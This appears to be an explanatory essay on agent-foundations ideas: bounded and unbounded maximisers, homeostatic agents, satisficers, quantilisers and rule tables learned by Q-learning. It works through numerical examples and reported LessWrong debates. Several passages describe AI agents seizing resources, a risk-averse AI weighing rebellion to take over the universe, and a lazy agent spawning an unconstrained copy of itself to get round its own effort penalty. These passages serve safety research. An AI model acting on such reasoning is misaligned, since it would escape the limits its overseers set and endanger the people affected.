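# Bounded and Unbounded Consequentialist Agents: When a Stack of Heuristics Behaves Like a Maximiser

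## The disagreement over bounded and unbounded agents

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that studies, largely in the abstract, what it means for a system to pursue goals. One question is how much of something a system seeks. A thirsty person drinks until the thirst is gone, while the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible, would never stop. A separate question is whether a system chooses actions by predicting their consequences or by applying rules it already has. People can easily confuse the two questions because they usually imagine the paperclip maximiser as both insatiable and brilliant at planning.

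The difference mattered in an early 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this literature first appeared. The user faul_sname, who had read the site for about fifteen years, asked why anyone should expect agents to look more like pursuers of one top-level goal as they become more capable. faul_sname accepted that resources and survival help with many goals, but did not see what would pressure an agent with several modest goals to become one with a single unbounded goal.

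The post described two agents that both end up writing articles for money, and someone who watched them for an afternoon might not be able to tell them apart. The paperclip maker writes because of an endless chain of reasoning: it must have more paperclips forever, so nobody may stop it, so it needs power, and so on through factories and money to articles with affiliate links. The other agent, which faul_sname called homeostatic, writes because its water is running low and water costs money. Once it has the water, that drive switches off and it stops writing.

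faul_sname would much rather deal with the agent that fetches water. It may well betray a partner, but at moments the partner can foresee, such as when the partner stands between it and water. A paperclip maximiser could cooperate for decades and then turn, because its model forecasts 0.01% more paperclips in the very long run. faul_sname compared this to doing business with someone whose sole mission is to maximise the number of sand crabs in North America. The crabs are harmless, but to predict a conflict of interest one would have to understand that person's entire theory of sand crab ecology.

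The modest agent is named after homeostasis, the process by which organisms keep quantities such as temperature or water within a workable range. A commenter linked to *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, which describes the usual assumption of an agent maximising some measure over unlimited time as a mathematical convenience that can yield pathological results. The post notes that organisms do not typically behave that way.

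Later in the thread, faul_sname regretted the phrase "unbounded consequentialist" and borrowed "wrapper-mind" from the blogger Nostalgebraist. A wrapper-mind is an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed final goal that they cannot change. The new term shifts attention from how much the agent wants to how its parts fit together, but not everyone in the thread made that shift. One commenter replied that the goal need not be simple. It could be as messy as human happiness, and the problem would be the agent pursuing it so hard that everything else becomes collateral damage.

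### From exploitable drives to a stack of heuristics

Another commenter raised a different objection, that a homeostatic agent is too easy to exploit. Anyone who can tamper with the quantity it maintains, or with the signal it uses to track that quantity, can steer it in ways its design did not allow for. For example, a lamp held next to a thermostat will leave the house cold. The commenter thought this weakness was tolerable in a tool that its owner fully controls, but disastrous in a system meant to keep order or win a war. The example in the thread was a bot that screens its owner's social circle for automated propaganda. Such a bot has opponents who will look for whatever its drives fail to cover.

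faul_sname conceded the point and then widened it. A homeostatic agent is finished once one of its feedback mechanisms starts pushing the wrong way, but so is a maximiser that plans with a model, if the model differs from the world somewhere and another agent finds the place. There is a general reason to expect such gaps. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent that is part of its environment has to rely on a model that fits inside that environment, so it cannot carry a copy of everything. How much an opponent can extract from a given gap is a further matter, and it need not be the same for both kinds of agent.

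The commenter replied that the argument had always been about unbounded versus bounded agents, not models versus rules. One could imagine "a giant stack of heuristics" that in practice acts like an unbounded consequentialist, and "you'd have a similar problem". In the commenter's view, models matter only because they seem an easier way to make an unbounded optimiser.

That short reply doesn't describe an actual stack or explain how to build one. It also doesn't specify what the "similar problem" is. It could be the vulnerability that faul_sname had just described, where a stack of rules has blind spots just as a model does. It could also be the danger an unbounded agent poses to everybody else. The rest of the comment suggests the second reading, since the commenter worried that a defensive system aggressive enough to get rid of all its adversaries might create a totalitarian society. A stack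 could share one of these problems with a maximiser without sharing the other.

The word "unbounded" also had more than one meaning in the exchange. When someone objected that unbounded maximisers are exploitable in just the same way, the commenter answered that a truly unbounded agent would have taken the manipulation into account. The commenter was using the word to describe the agent's foresight, while the objector had meant only an agent that maximises the expected value of something, without suggesting that its reasoning has no limits. In the sense relevant to the argument about stacks of heuristics, an unbounded agent pursues an objective that never counts as sufficiently achieved, across unlimited time and space.

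### Policies, utilities and consequentialists

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a company or a chess program. An agent's *policy* is the complete rule that links every situation it could meet to an action. The policy doesn't include how the agent arrives at the action, so a machine that looks up its moves in an enormous table has the same policy as one that works out each move afresh, provided they always make the same moves. In these terms, the commenter claims that a stack of heuristics might have the same policy as an unbounded planner, or nearly the same.

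The planner's internal reasoning is consequentialist. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines such a reasoner as one that takes an action because it forecasts that the action will lead to an outcome it prefers. This requires some ability to forecast and some preference among outcomes. The reasoner may also work backwards from the outcome it wants, identifying what would bring about each step until it reaches something it can do now.

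Forecasts are rarely certain, and this is where numbers come in. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that stands for how strongly the agent favours it. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability that the action leads to that outcome:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a paperclip maker can keep its old machine, which will certainly make 100 paperclips, or rebuild it for a 60% chance of 300 and a 40% chance of none. If utility is the number of paperclips, keeping the machine has an expected utility of 100, and rebuilding it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 0 = 180. A *maximiser* takes the option with the highest expected utility, so it rebuilds the machine.

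If 300 paperclips instead have a utility of 100, 100 paperclips a utility of 90, and no paperclips a utility of 0, the outcomes rank the same as before. But rebuilding now has an expected utility of 60, less than the 90 from the old machine, so the agent does not rebuild. A ranking alone cannot settle the choice, which is why Arbital holds that a coherent agent facing uncertain outcomes needs a utility function.

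The same example separates maximising from being unbounded. A maker with an order for exactly 100 paperclips, and no use for more, would value 100 and 300 equally. It would keep the old machine, and it would still be maximising expected utility. (Whether a target of this kind really brings an agent to a halt is contested, since it might go on forever making sure of its 100.)

*Consequentialists one way pattern traps*, an essay on how the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the word "consequentialist", applies it to agents in general, "including wholly amoral agents". This use is separate from moral consequentialism, which is a view about what people ought to do. The essay's author had noticed that even full-time alignment researchers around the London office of the MATS training programme disagreed quite a bit about what consequentialism involves.

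Game theorists have a related difficulty, because whether someone is a consequentialist depends partly on what the theorist counts as an outcome. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes someone who, on leaving a room, slams the door only if they believe that Barbara would have started shouting had they stayed. If outcomes consist only of actions that take place, this person is not a consequentialist, because their preference depends on shouting that never happens. If outcomes also include what Barbara would have done, the person can be a consequentialist.

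By Arbital's definition, a stack of heuristics that doesn't choose its actions by forecasting their outcomes is not a consequentialist, however it behaves. The commenter wrote only that a stack might "de-facto act like" one. The argument therefore depends on a broader definition, in which a *consequentialist agent* is any system whose behaviour is organised around bringing about certain outcomes. Whether a particular stack meets that definition has to be judged case by case.

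A *heuristic* is a fixed rule that links a type of situation to a response without computing the consequences afresh. In a separate discussion on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, faul_sname made a similar distinction between model-based agents and agents that are a "big bag" of responses to particular inputs, shaped by past reinforcement. A model-based agent keeps an explicit model of its environment and of what its actions would do, and takes the action with the best forecast. faul_sname's example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo as a whole is model-based because it looks ahead through possible continuations before it moves, but its policy network alone is a bag of responses because it goes straight from a board position to promising moves.

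### Four kinds of agent

With the terms in place, the two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Bounded | Unbounded |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | A chess program confined to legal moves | A paperclip maximiser |
| **Heuristic** | A thermostat | A firm whose routines always seek more revenue |

The chess program shows that a system can plan without having unlimited goals or options. Arbital counts a program that searches far ahead in the game tree as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. It forecasts outcomes and picks the move that scores best. But its objective is complete at checkmate, and it can act only by making moves on the board, so distracting the opponent is not an option. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, can use anything in the world as a means, and no number of paperclips completes its task.

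A thermostat is a simple example of a bounded system of rules. It turns the heating on below a certain temperature and off above it, without forecasting anything.

The disagreement is over the firm's cell, which is for systems that are both heuristic and unbounded. If real and competent systems can be both, then removing explicit planning from a system does not remove the problem with unbounded pursuit. If they cannot, the commenter's stack of heuristics is only a thought experiment, and someone worried about unbounded agents could concentrate on systems that plan.

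faul_sname came close to granting that the cell has occupants. Asked what kind of agents they traded with in daily life, faul_sname first answered homeostatic ones exclusively, and gave a landlord as an example: he rents out the house for money that buys things like food and status, and would presumably stop if he had enough of everything money can get him. An edit then added that some corporations have drives to acquire resources which do not weaken as the resources come in. In many cases, faul_sname wrote, this leads to the same behaviour as a real attempt to maximise future resources by any available means. Most public companies, in faul_sname's view, do not start from market value and derive every subgoal from it, so where such behaviour appears, it need not come from a single plan at the top.

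The firm is more than a stack of heuristics, though, because it employs people who forecast and plan, and who change its routines when those stop bringing in revenue. Without these people, it is much less clear that the remaining rules would keep bringing in revenue in an unfamiliar market.

faul_sname pressed a similar doubt about trained systems in the Alignment Forum discussion. The proposal there was to train a hundred stamp-collecting agents in parallel, adjust their weights every ten days, and every fifty days copy the fifty best over the fifty worst. Its proposer expected this to select agents that maximise stamps over the whole period. faul_sname expected agents that repeat behaviours similar to those that had brought in stamps before. Some of those behaviours might look far ahead, but repeating what worked is not the same as choosing whatever now promises the most stamps, and the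 difference would show once the old methods stopped paying.

The same discussion bears on the commenter's aside that models are the easier route to an unbounded optimiser. faul_sname accepted that training could produce explicit forecasting as the best policy if the model is very accurate, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and no easily found set of rules does better with the same computation. But faul_sname did not expect all three conditions to hold outside toy problems. If that is right, training may often produce rules first, and the heuristic row of the table matters more than the aside implies.

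The distinction between the rows may be gradual. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (ricraz) discusses shard theory, which describes an agent's values as built from many small decision-influences, or "shards". The original account estimated that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. For Ngo, the point of the theory is that it allows a spectrum from heuristic to agent, along which low-level heuristics may combine into high-level agents with consequentialist goals. This partly supports the commenter's point about the stack, but a stack far enough along the spectrum may have acquired something like a model, which would put it in the same cell as the paperclip maximiser.

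## What bounded can mean, and whether a set point is enough

The commenter who brought up the giant stack of heuristics said the argument was about bounded and unbounded agents. But an agent can be bounded in at least five ways, and it can be bounded in one of them without being bounded in any of the others. So two people may agree that an agent is bounded and still expect quite different behaviour from it.

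| What has a limit | An agent limited in this way |
|---|---|
| Utility | One whose utility rises towards 1 as it gets richer, but never passes 1 |
| Scope | One that wants as many paperclips as possible by midnight and cares about nothing afterwards |
| A drive | One that looks for water until it has enough |
| Computation | A paperclip maximiser running on a slow computer |
| Optimisation effort | One that picks at random from the best tenth of the things a person might do |

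Whether an agent is unbounded in the main sense depends on the scope of its goals and on whether its drives ever switch off. The other limits can change how an agent pursues an unlimited objective without changing the objective.

### Ceilings and deadlines

It is easy to mistake a ceiling on utility for contentment. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to avoid gambling with resources, recommends this utility function:

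u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With wealth in dollars and α at 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $394 has a utility of 0.98, and the whole universe has a utility just under 1. This agent always prefers more money to less, but it will risk very little to get more. Forethought imagines it choosing between a rebellion with a 50% chance of winning the universe and cooperation with a 51% chance of receiving $394. The rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5 and cooperation about 0.5001, so the agent cooperates. It would still take the universe if it could have it for certain.

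The agent with the midnight deadline has no ceiling on how much it wants, so until midnight it has a strong reason to seize factories and steel. A limit in space is no more reliable, because an agent that cares only about one room may still want to control the whole street to keep out burglars and floods.

### One hundred paperclips in a bin

A natural way to limit a paperclip maker is to ask it for a fixed number. Suppose an agent has a utility of 1 if exactly 100 paperclips are in a bin, and 0 otherwise. Its utility can't exceed 1, and an extra paperclip in the bin would reduce it to 0, so the agent will not turn the planet into paperclips. Its expected utility is the probability that the bin holds exactly 100.

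Suppose the bin is full and the agent is 99% sure of the count. It may have miscounted, or somebody may take a paperclip. A fortress around the bin would raise the probability from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of 0.009. If the agent loses nothing by building it, building it has the higher expected utility, so a maximiser builds it. A second wall might then raise the probability to 0.9999, a gain of another 0.0009. Each gain is smaller than the last but still positive. Nick Bostrom gave the example of an agent that wants only 32 paperclips, and *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post on LessWrong, discusses when such an agent would stop.

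Subtracting a penalty for effort from the agent's utility does make it stop. If the penalty for building the fortress is 0.01, the agent would lose 0.001 overall, so it leaves the bin alone. At 99% certainty it can gain at most 0.01 by any means, so no project with a larger penalty is worthwhile. But a recount that carries a penalty of 0.0001 and raises the probability to 0.995 would still be worth doing. The agent stops because of the effort penalty, and it would start again if the penalty became small enough.

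Another approach is to change how the agent decides. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent that is content once its *expected* utility reaches a certain level. If its utility is the number of paperclips and its target is 9, it is content when it is 90% sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't make more or keep recounting the ones it has. The post distinguishes this agent from one that is content once its actual utility reaches a certain level, which is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, like the agent with the bin.

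A satisficer with a target of 0.95 would accept the bin at 0.99, but it would also accept the fortress. The rule determines which options are acceptable but not which of them the agent should take, so it gives the agent no reason to build the fortress or to avoid building it.

### Limits on thinking and on optimising

The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing as a way to choose when examining every option is impractical. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. They want a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with a continental breakfast. They look at rooms one at a time and book the first that meets all four conditions.

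This method treats a $149 room and a $1 room as equally good, and it ignores anything outside the four conditions, such as a rewards programme. It would also reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and might then accept a barely adequate one at the top of the price range. Thorstad still considers satisficing rational in many settings, because searching takes time and effort, some calculations are beyond people's abilities, and simple rules reliably do better than complex ones in some environments. LessWrong's *Bounded Rationality* likewise describes bounded rationality as a type of rationality rather than irrationality.

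We can't infer how much an agent wants from limits on its computation. A financier who can never have enough money might well book the first acceptable hotel, because comparing more hotels would take time away from making money. Satisficing on the hotel then helps the financier maximise wealth. Conversely, a computer with unlimited processing power could have the sole task of making one cup of tea.

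An agent also cannot always calculate how much calculation is worthwhile. Choosing how to decide is itself a decision that takes effort, and so is choosing how to make that choice. Thorstad calls this the regress problem and observes that real agents of limited ability typically do not use such layered descriptions of their choices. So in practice, even an agent with an unlimited goal will at some point follow a rule without deliberating about it.

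A *quantiliser* limits how hard an agent optimises. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks these by expected utility, keeps the top 10%, say, and picks one of those at random.

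A top-10% quantiliser samples only from the top tenth of its base distribution, so any given action is at most ten times as likely as before. Taylor's guarantee follows from this. If actions do some harm that the utility function leaves out, the expected harm from a top-10% quantiliser is at most ten times that of the base distribution. For the top 1%, the factor is 100. If one person in 10,000 would build a fortress around a bin of paperclips, the chance that a top-10% quantiliser builds one is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the fortress is free and has the highest expected utility.

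The quantiliser may need as much computation as a maximiser, since it has to rank the same options, even though it makes less use of the ranking. Its guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition may be a problem because the increases in probability multiply. If an agent quantilises five decisions separately, and each time can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, it can make a particular sequence of five actions up to 100,000 times as likely.

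Quantilisers still rank actions by a utility function. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes research on agents that have no utility function, partly because its authors doubt that anyone could write one that adequately makes a powerful system behave morally.

### Three ways to keep the water level steady

None of these designs is quite what faul_sname had in mind. The homeostatic agent has a *set point*, a target value for something like its water supply, and an acceptable range around it. This sounds like a complete description, but it leaves open what the agent does about the future. Here are three rules for an agent whose water level on day t is xₜ and whose set point is x*:

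- **Thermostat rule:** if the level is outside its range, act to bring it back.
- **Long-run rule:** choose the policy that minimises the expected value of Σ (xₜ − x*)², summed over all future days.
- **Threshold rule:** if the chance of the level leaving its range in the next T days is above some threshold, act until that chance is back below it.

The thermostat rule lets the agent rest whenever its tank is full, even if the forecast is for a terrible drought.

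Under the long-run rule, the agent almost always has reason to keep working, even when its tank is full. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day of a shortage that leaves it 10 litres below its set point for that day. The squared deviation is 100, so the expected loss is 1 per day. A second tank that halves the risk would reduce the expected loss by 0.5 a day for as long as the agent lasts. Unless the rule also counts effort as a loss, the agent should build the second tank and then consider a third. An agent with the same set point but the thermostat rule would do nothing while its tank was full.

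With the threshold rule, a great deal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a drought has a 1% chance of starting on any given day, independently of other days, and that the agent acts when the risk over its planning period is above 10%. The chance of at least one drought in T days is

1 − 0.99^T

For an agent that plans ten days ahead, this is 9.6%, so the agent rests. For one that plans eleven days ahead, it is 10.5%, so the agent works. For one that plans 1,000 days ahead, it is over 99.9%.

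The agent that plans 1,000 days ahead can stop once the 1,000-day risk is below 10%, whereas the long-run rule would have it continue. To get there, it must cut the daily risk to about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of what it was. That could take a reservoir, rights to the river, and perhaps fewer neighbours drawing from it. An agent that looks ahead forever would have to keep reducing the daily risk without end, because any constant daily risk eventually adds up to near certainty.

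Each morning, the agent that plans ten days ahead calculates a 9.6% risk of drought over those ten days and rests. Over 1,000 days, it will almost certainly face a drought it did nothing to prepare for.

### The charge that a homeostatic agent is a maximiser in disguise

A commenter in the LessWrong thread asked faul_sname whether a homeostatic agent, when something triggers it to act, also tries to reduce the chance of being out of balance in the future or to prolong the time it spends in balance. If it does, the commenter wrote, it is an unbounded maximiser "under a paper-thin disguise". If it doesn't, the commenter argued, it is probably not a powerful agent, because power means the ability to steer distant parts of the world into some target state.

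The commenter allowed one exception, which is that somebody could deliberately design an agent with an advanced mind and short-sighted goals. But the commenter thought a crude selection process that produced unambitious agents would also fail to give them advanced skills.

faul_sname answered with something close to the threshold rule. The agent has an internal simulator of the world, and when this predicts observations outside the acceptable bounds, the agent acts until the prediction is back within them. So the agent does have a drive to reduce the future chance of imbalance. But this drive is one of several, and it tells the agent to reduce the chance if it is above a threshold, not to minimise it. faul_sname still saw no pressure that would make such an agent single-minded, and no reason why an agent shaped by that pressure would come to dominate its environment.

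The drought example partly supports the reply's point about thresholds. An agent that has to reduce a risk to 10%, rather than minimise it, can finish. But the threshold doesn't determine how much the agent must do first. With a long enough planning period, it could acquire a whole river before it finished, and it would hardly matter to the people downstream that it would eventually stop. The commenter's dilemma therefore works as an objection to the long-run rule and the thermostat rule, which fall on opposite sides of it, but the threshold rule can fall almost anywhere in between.

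Having several drives helps less than it first appears, because an agent with several drives can still follow the long-run rule. It could minimise the squared deviations of its water, food and temperature over all future time, which only adds terms to the sum. The drives do compete for the agent's time, since it can't hunt while it is guarding the well. But some resources serve every drive. Money buys water, food and heating, so an agent with many drives may have more reason to accumulate money than an agent with one.

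The two also disagreed about people. faul_sname took humans as a counterexample to the claim about selection, because nobody designed them and they have advanced skills, yet they do not pursue unbounded goals. The commenter replied that people do pursue power, money and security as unbounded goals, and that to the extent they don't, they "end up accomplishing little". The commenter had in mind someone who devotes everything to becoming a multibillionaire or winning a war.

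That describes some people for some of their lives. It shows that evolved drives can produce open-ended pursuit, but most people with a comfortable supply of water do not devote themselves to securing it for the next thousand years. The commenter's definition of power does not settle the matter either. faul_sname pointed out that evolution has transformed distant parts of the world without any target state, so it would not count as powerful agency under this definition.

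### When staying in balance is the same as maximising reward

The long-run rule has a counterpart in neuroscience. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, usually assume that agents try to collect as much reward as they can. Physiologists describe animals as trying to keep variables such as temperature and glucose near their set points. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) proved that under certain conditions these two objectives are the same.

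They start by defining an animal's drive as the distance between its internal state and its ideal state. If hᵢ is the current level of one quantity and h*ᵢ is its set point, the drive is

D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the quantities that the body regulates, and n and m control how steeply the drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive. A meal is rewarding when the animal is hungry, and more so when it is hungrier. A meal large enough to carry the animal well past its set point can have a negative reward.

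Now suppose that rewards count for less the later they come, so that each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If D₀ is the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on, the total discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Collecting the terms for each D gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so it can increase the total only by making the bracket smaller. The bracket is the discounted sum of all future deviations, so among paths that end at the set point, the path with the most reward is also the one with the smallest discounted sum.

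Without discounting, the equivalence fails. Suppose an animal has a drive of 10. On one path, its drive falls to 5, then to 0, and stays there for a step. On another, it rises to 20, then falls to 5 and then to 0. If γ is 1, both paths give a total reward of 10, because the animal regains the reward it lost when its drive rose. An animal that learned only from this reward would have no reason to avoid nearly dying of thirst, provided it got a drink in the end. If γ is 0.9, the direct path gives 9.5 and the detour 7.55.

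An agent can therefore have set points for everything it cares about and still be a maximiser. This supports the commenter who spoke of a disguise, but only on the question of form, because the discounting matters a great deal. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, a deviation 1,000 days away counts for about 0.004% of what it would count for today, so the agent has little reason to secure its water that far ahead. With the same set point and a factor of 0.99999, the deviation counts for 99%.

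Keramati and Gutkin also show that such an agent learns to act before its internal state leaves the set point. In an earlier experiment, rats received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was significant on the first day but gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent rewarded only for reducing its drive learned the same response.

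Ordinary homeostasis thus includes anticipation, which can come from learned associations without a long-term plan. The rats prepared for an injection that was about to arrive, which falls short of stockpiling resources against future disturbances.

An agent can also maintain a level different from its set point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a small fixed bonus to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of the animal's hunger. Simulated animals with ordinary food settled at their set point, while those with tasty food settled above it, once the growing penalty for excess outweighed the bonus. The theory covers only rewards tied to a regulatory system. Keramati and Gutkin leave open how to extend it to social rewards or novelty, for which it may be hardest to say how much is enough.

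### Pihlakas's case for several set points

Roland Pihlakas, who wrote the post on multi-objective homeostasis that came up in the LessWrong thread, has also tested language models on homeostatic tasks. Pihlakas argues that AI systems should have many objectives, each with its own target, and should treat too much of something as a failure, just as they treat too little. This is stricter than asking them not to try too hard. For most biological needs, an excess harms what the agent was pursuing, as when someone drinks far too much water.

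Pihlakas's suggested formula adds up the squared distance of each objective from its target, so a lower total is better. If an agent has two needs and each is 3 units off, the total is 9 + 9 = 18. If one need is exactly right and the other is 6 units off, the total is 36. The agent does better to look after both needs moderately than to perfect one and neglect the other. As an objective nears its target, further improvements to it are worth less, so the agent turns to whatever is furthest off. When everything is close enough, it can remain idle, and Pihlakas expects it to resist interruption less than a simple maximiser would.

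Squaring works well for deviations that already exist, and it keeps the agent from neglecting any one of its needs. But once the agent starts predicting, squaring also makes it take rare disasters very seriously. A 1% chance of being 100 litres short adds 0.01 × 100² = 100 to the expected total, as much as being 10 litres short for certain. Without squaring, it would count only as much as a certain shortage of 1 litre. The agent built the fortress to guard against rare disasters.

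Forethought discusses a similar worry that its risk-averse AI systems, whose utility has a ceiling but can fall very low, might try to take over to prevent catastrophes. It answers that such a system cares almost as much about softening a catastrophe as about preventing it, and could use its payment for cooperating to do some of that softening. The system would then cooperate as long as it thought payment was more likely than a successful takeover. But that condition may not hold for a system powerful enough to be nearly sure of success.

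Pihlakas notes that an AI with an excessively strong safety constraint might devote the entire universe to checking that it is safe, and he wants safety measures to have diminishing returns too. He also accepts that some objectives, such as accumulating money or building guarantees against future risks, have no natural target. He proposes utility functions that flatten out for these objectives, so that the agent prefers moderate success at many things to extreme success at a few.

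Diminishing returns alone do not stop an agent, as the shrinking gains from the fortress showed. The next step must also have a downside. Having many objectives creates one, because time and materials used for another wall are unavailable for other needs, so the agent does not require an artificial penalty on effort. This works less well when resources are plentiful, since an agent that can build the wall and still meet all its other needs gives up very little by building it.

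### The lazy agent and its tireless copy

One reader of Pihlakas's post thought there was a way around this. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is also lazy, so that every thought and action is mildly unpleasant to it. It won't build a fortress for a tiny gain in the probability that the bin holds exactly 100, because that seems like a lot of work. But it could rent server time and run a copy of its code without the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise that probability while the original rested.

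The reader compared this to a person who can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job and takes Adderall to get out of debt. Having other objectives wouldn't necessarily prevent it either, because an agent that would rather have lunch than build a fortress can have lunch while the copy builds the fortress.

A penalty on effort limits an agent only if it covers everything the agent sets in motion. In the earlier example, building the fortress would have gained the agent 0.009 but carried an effort penalty of 0.01, so the agent didn't build it. Suppose the agent could instead launch a copy of itself to build the fortress, and the penalty for launching it were only 0.001. If the agent counts only its own effort, its net gain is 0.009 − 0.001 = 0.008, so it launches the copy. If it also counts the copy's effort, the total penalty is 0.011, which is more than the gain, so it doesn't.

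Pihlakas agreed that this could plausibly happen, and he regards homeostasis as only one of several properties that a safe agent needs. But he denied that the copy would have no drawbacks, since the main agent would be responsible for whatever its sub-agent did. A properly built sub-agent would also respect the main agent's other objectives and account for the diminishing returns from building walls. He added that a homeostatic agent works as hard as it must to reach its targets, so homeostasis isn't laziness. And somebody who asks for 100 paperclips probably wants to use them, so the number in the bin needn't stay at 100 once the job is done.

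Much of this describes how a sub-agent ought to behave, but doesn't explain why an agent that cares about only one bin would build one that behaves that way. Legal responsibility, for example, restrains an agent only if the penalties affect something it cares about and it expects to be caught. An agent with many real needs has a better reason to build such a sub-agent, because a tireless copy could damage the things the original wants to keep in balance, but the original has to foresee that damage.

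Quantilisers offer a different defence. MIRI acknowledges that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising can be a very effective way to reach a target, but it isn't necessarily an effective way to quantilise. If people would almost never hand a decision over to a maximiser, the base distribution gives that action a tiny probability, and the quantiliser can multiply that probability by at most a fixed factor. For a top-1% quantiliser the factor is 100, so if the base probability is 1 in 100,000, the quantiliser would hand over a decision with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

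The protection is weaker if delegating looks normal. People routinely hire contractors and leave programs running overnight, so a base distribution that reflects human behaviour will include these as ordinary actions. Launching a tireless copy might look equally ordinary.

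## How fixed rules can add up to maximising behaviour

A set of fixed rules can maximise something that does not appear in any of the rules. This can happen because somebody copied the rules from a planner, because the agent learned them by trial and error, or because evolution eliminated agents whose rules worked against each other.

### Copying a planner

Suppose an agent moves one cell at a time along a row of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 2, 3 or 4. Entering cell 1 gives a reward of 2, entering cell 5 gives a reward of 10, and entering either cell ends the run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, as it did for Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals.

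A planner with γ = 0.9 is in cell 2. If it goes left, it gets 2 straight away. If it goes right, it gets 10 on its third step, which is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 now, so it goes right. It can make the same comparison in the other cells:

| Cell | Value of heading for cell 1 | Value of heading for cell 5 | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8.1 | Step right |
| 3 | 1.8 | 9 | Step right |
| 4 | 1.62 | 10 | Step right |

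Now delete the two middle columns. An agent that looks up its moves in what remains will behave exactly like the planner and collect the same rewards, although its three rules contain no rewards and no forecasts. (The rules would also suit an agent that simply likes stepping right, so it takes more than the table to show that "maximiser" is anything but a label.)

With γ = 0.4, the planner discounts later rewards more heavily. From cell 2, the 10 on the right is worth 0.4² × 10 = 1.6, which is less than 2, so the rule for cell 2 changes to "step left". The other two rules stay the same. The table therefore reflects how heavily the planner discounted later rewards, even though none of the rules refers to time.

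It does this only roughly. The rule for cell 2 changes at a γ of about 0.447, where γ² × 10 = 2, so planners with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 produce the same table. Adding one more cell on the right would separate them, because the 10 would then be worth 1.25 to the first planner and 9.7 to the second. Someone who watches a stack of rules only over short distances may not be able to tell how far ahead it effectively looks.

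The same method works for any deterministic policy in a finite environment. A designer can list every state and record what the planner would do in each. The table doesn't need a row for every possible history, as long as the current state includes everything that affects what happens next. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, note that in such a finite world with discounted rewards, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and never changes. So a fixed table can do as well as any agent, including one that remembers its whole past.

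A machine that follows a finite table of rules can also pursue something without end. For example, a machine might have three rules: if there is wire, bend it into a paperclip; if there is no wire but there is money, buy wire; if there is neither, sell some paperclips. None of these rules makes the machine stop, and because it doesn't count its paperclips, no rule could make it stop at 100.

Copying a planner moves the computation for planning to the start. The Effective Altruism Forum post *orthogonality is expensive* explains that a system with a learned policy spreads this up-front computation over its lifetime, so each decision takes little. But copying requires an existing planner, so the stack gets its maximising behaviour from a system that had a model. This fits the LessWrong commenter's remark that models seem an easier way to make an unbounded optimiser.

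### Learning the table by trial and error

*Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, requires neither a planner nor a model of the environment. The agent keeps a number Q(x, a) for each action a in each state x. This is its estimate of the discounted reward it will get if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. When it takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state y, it updates the number:

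Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, a) + α [r + γ max_b Q(y, b)]

The part in square brackets is a new estimate, the sum of the reward the agent just received and the discounted value of the action with the highest estimated value in the new state. The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

In the row of cells, let every estimate start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and send the agent from cell 2 to cell 5 four times. Its estimates for stepping right are then:

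| After run | From cell 2 | From cell 3 | From cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, only the last step earns a reward, so only the estimate for cell 4 changes. On the second, the estimate for cell 3 rises because stepping right from there leads to cell 4, which now has a high value. The information travels back one cell per run. After four runs, the estimate for going right from cell 2 is already above 2, the most the agent could get by going left. The agent ends up with the planner's values without ever looking more than one step ahead. It could then discard the numbers and keep only the three rules.

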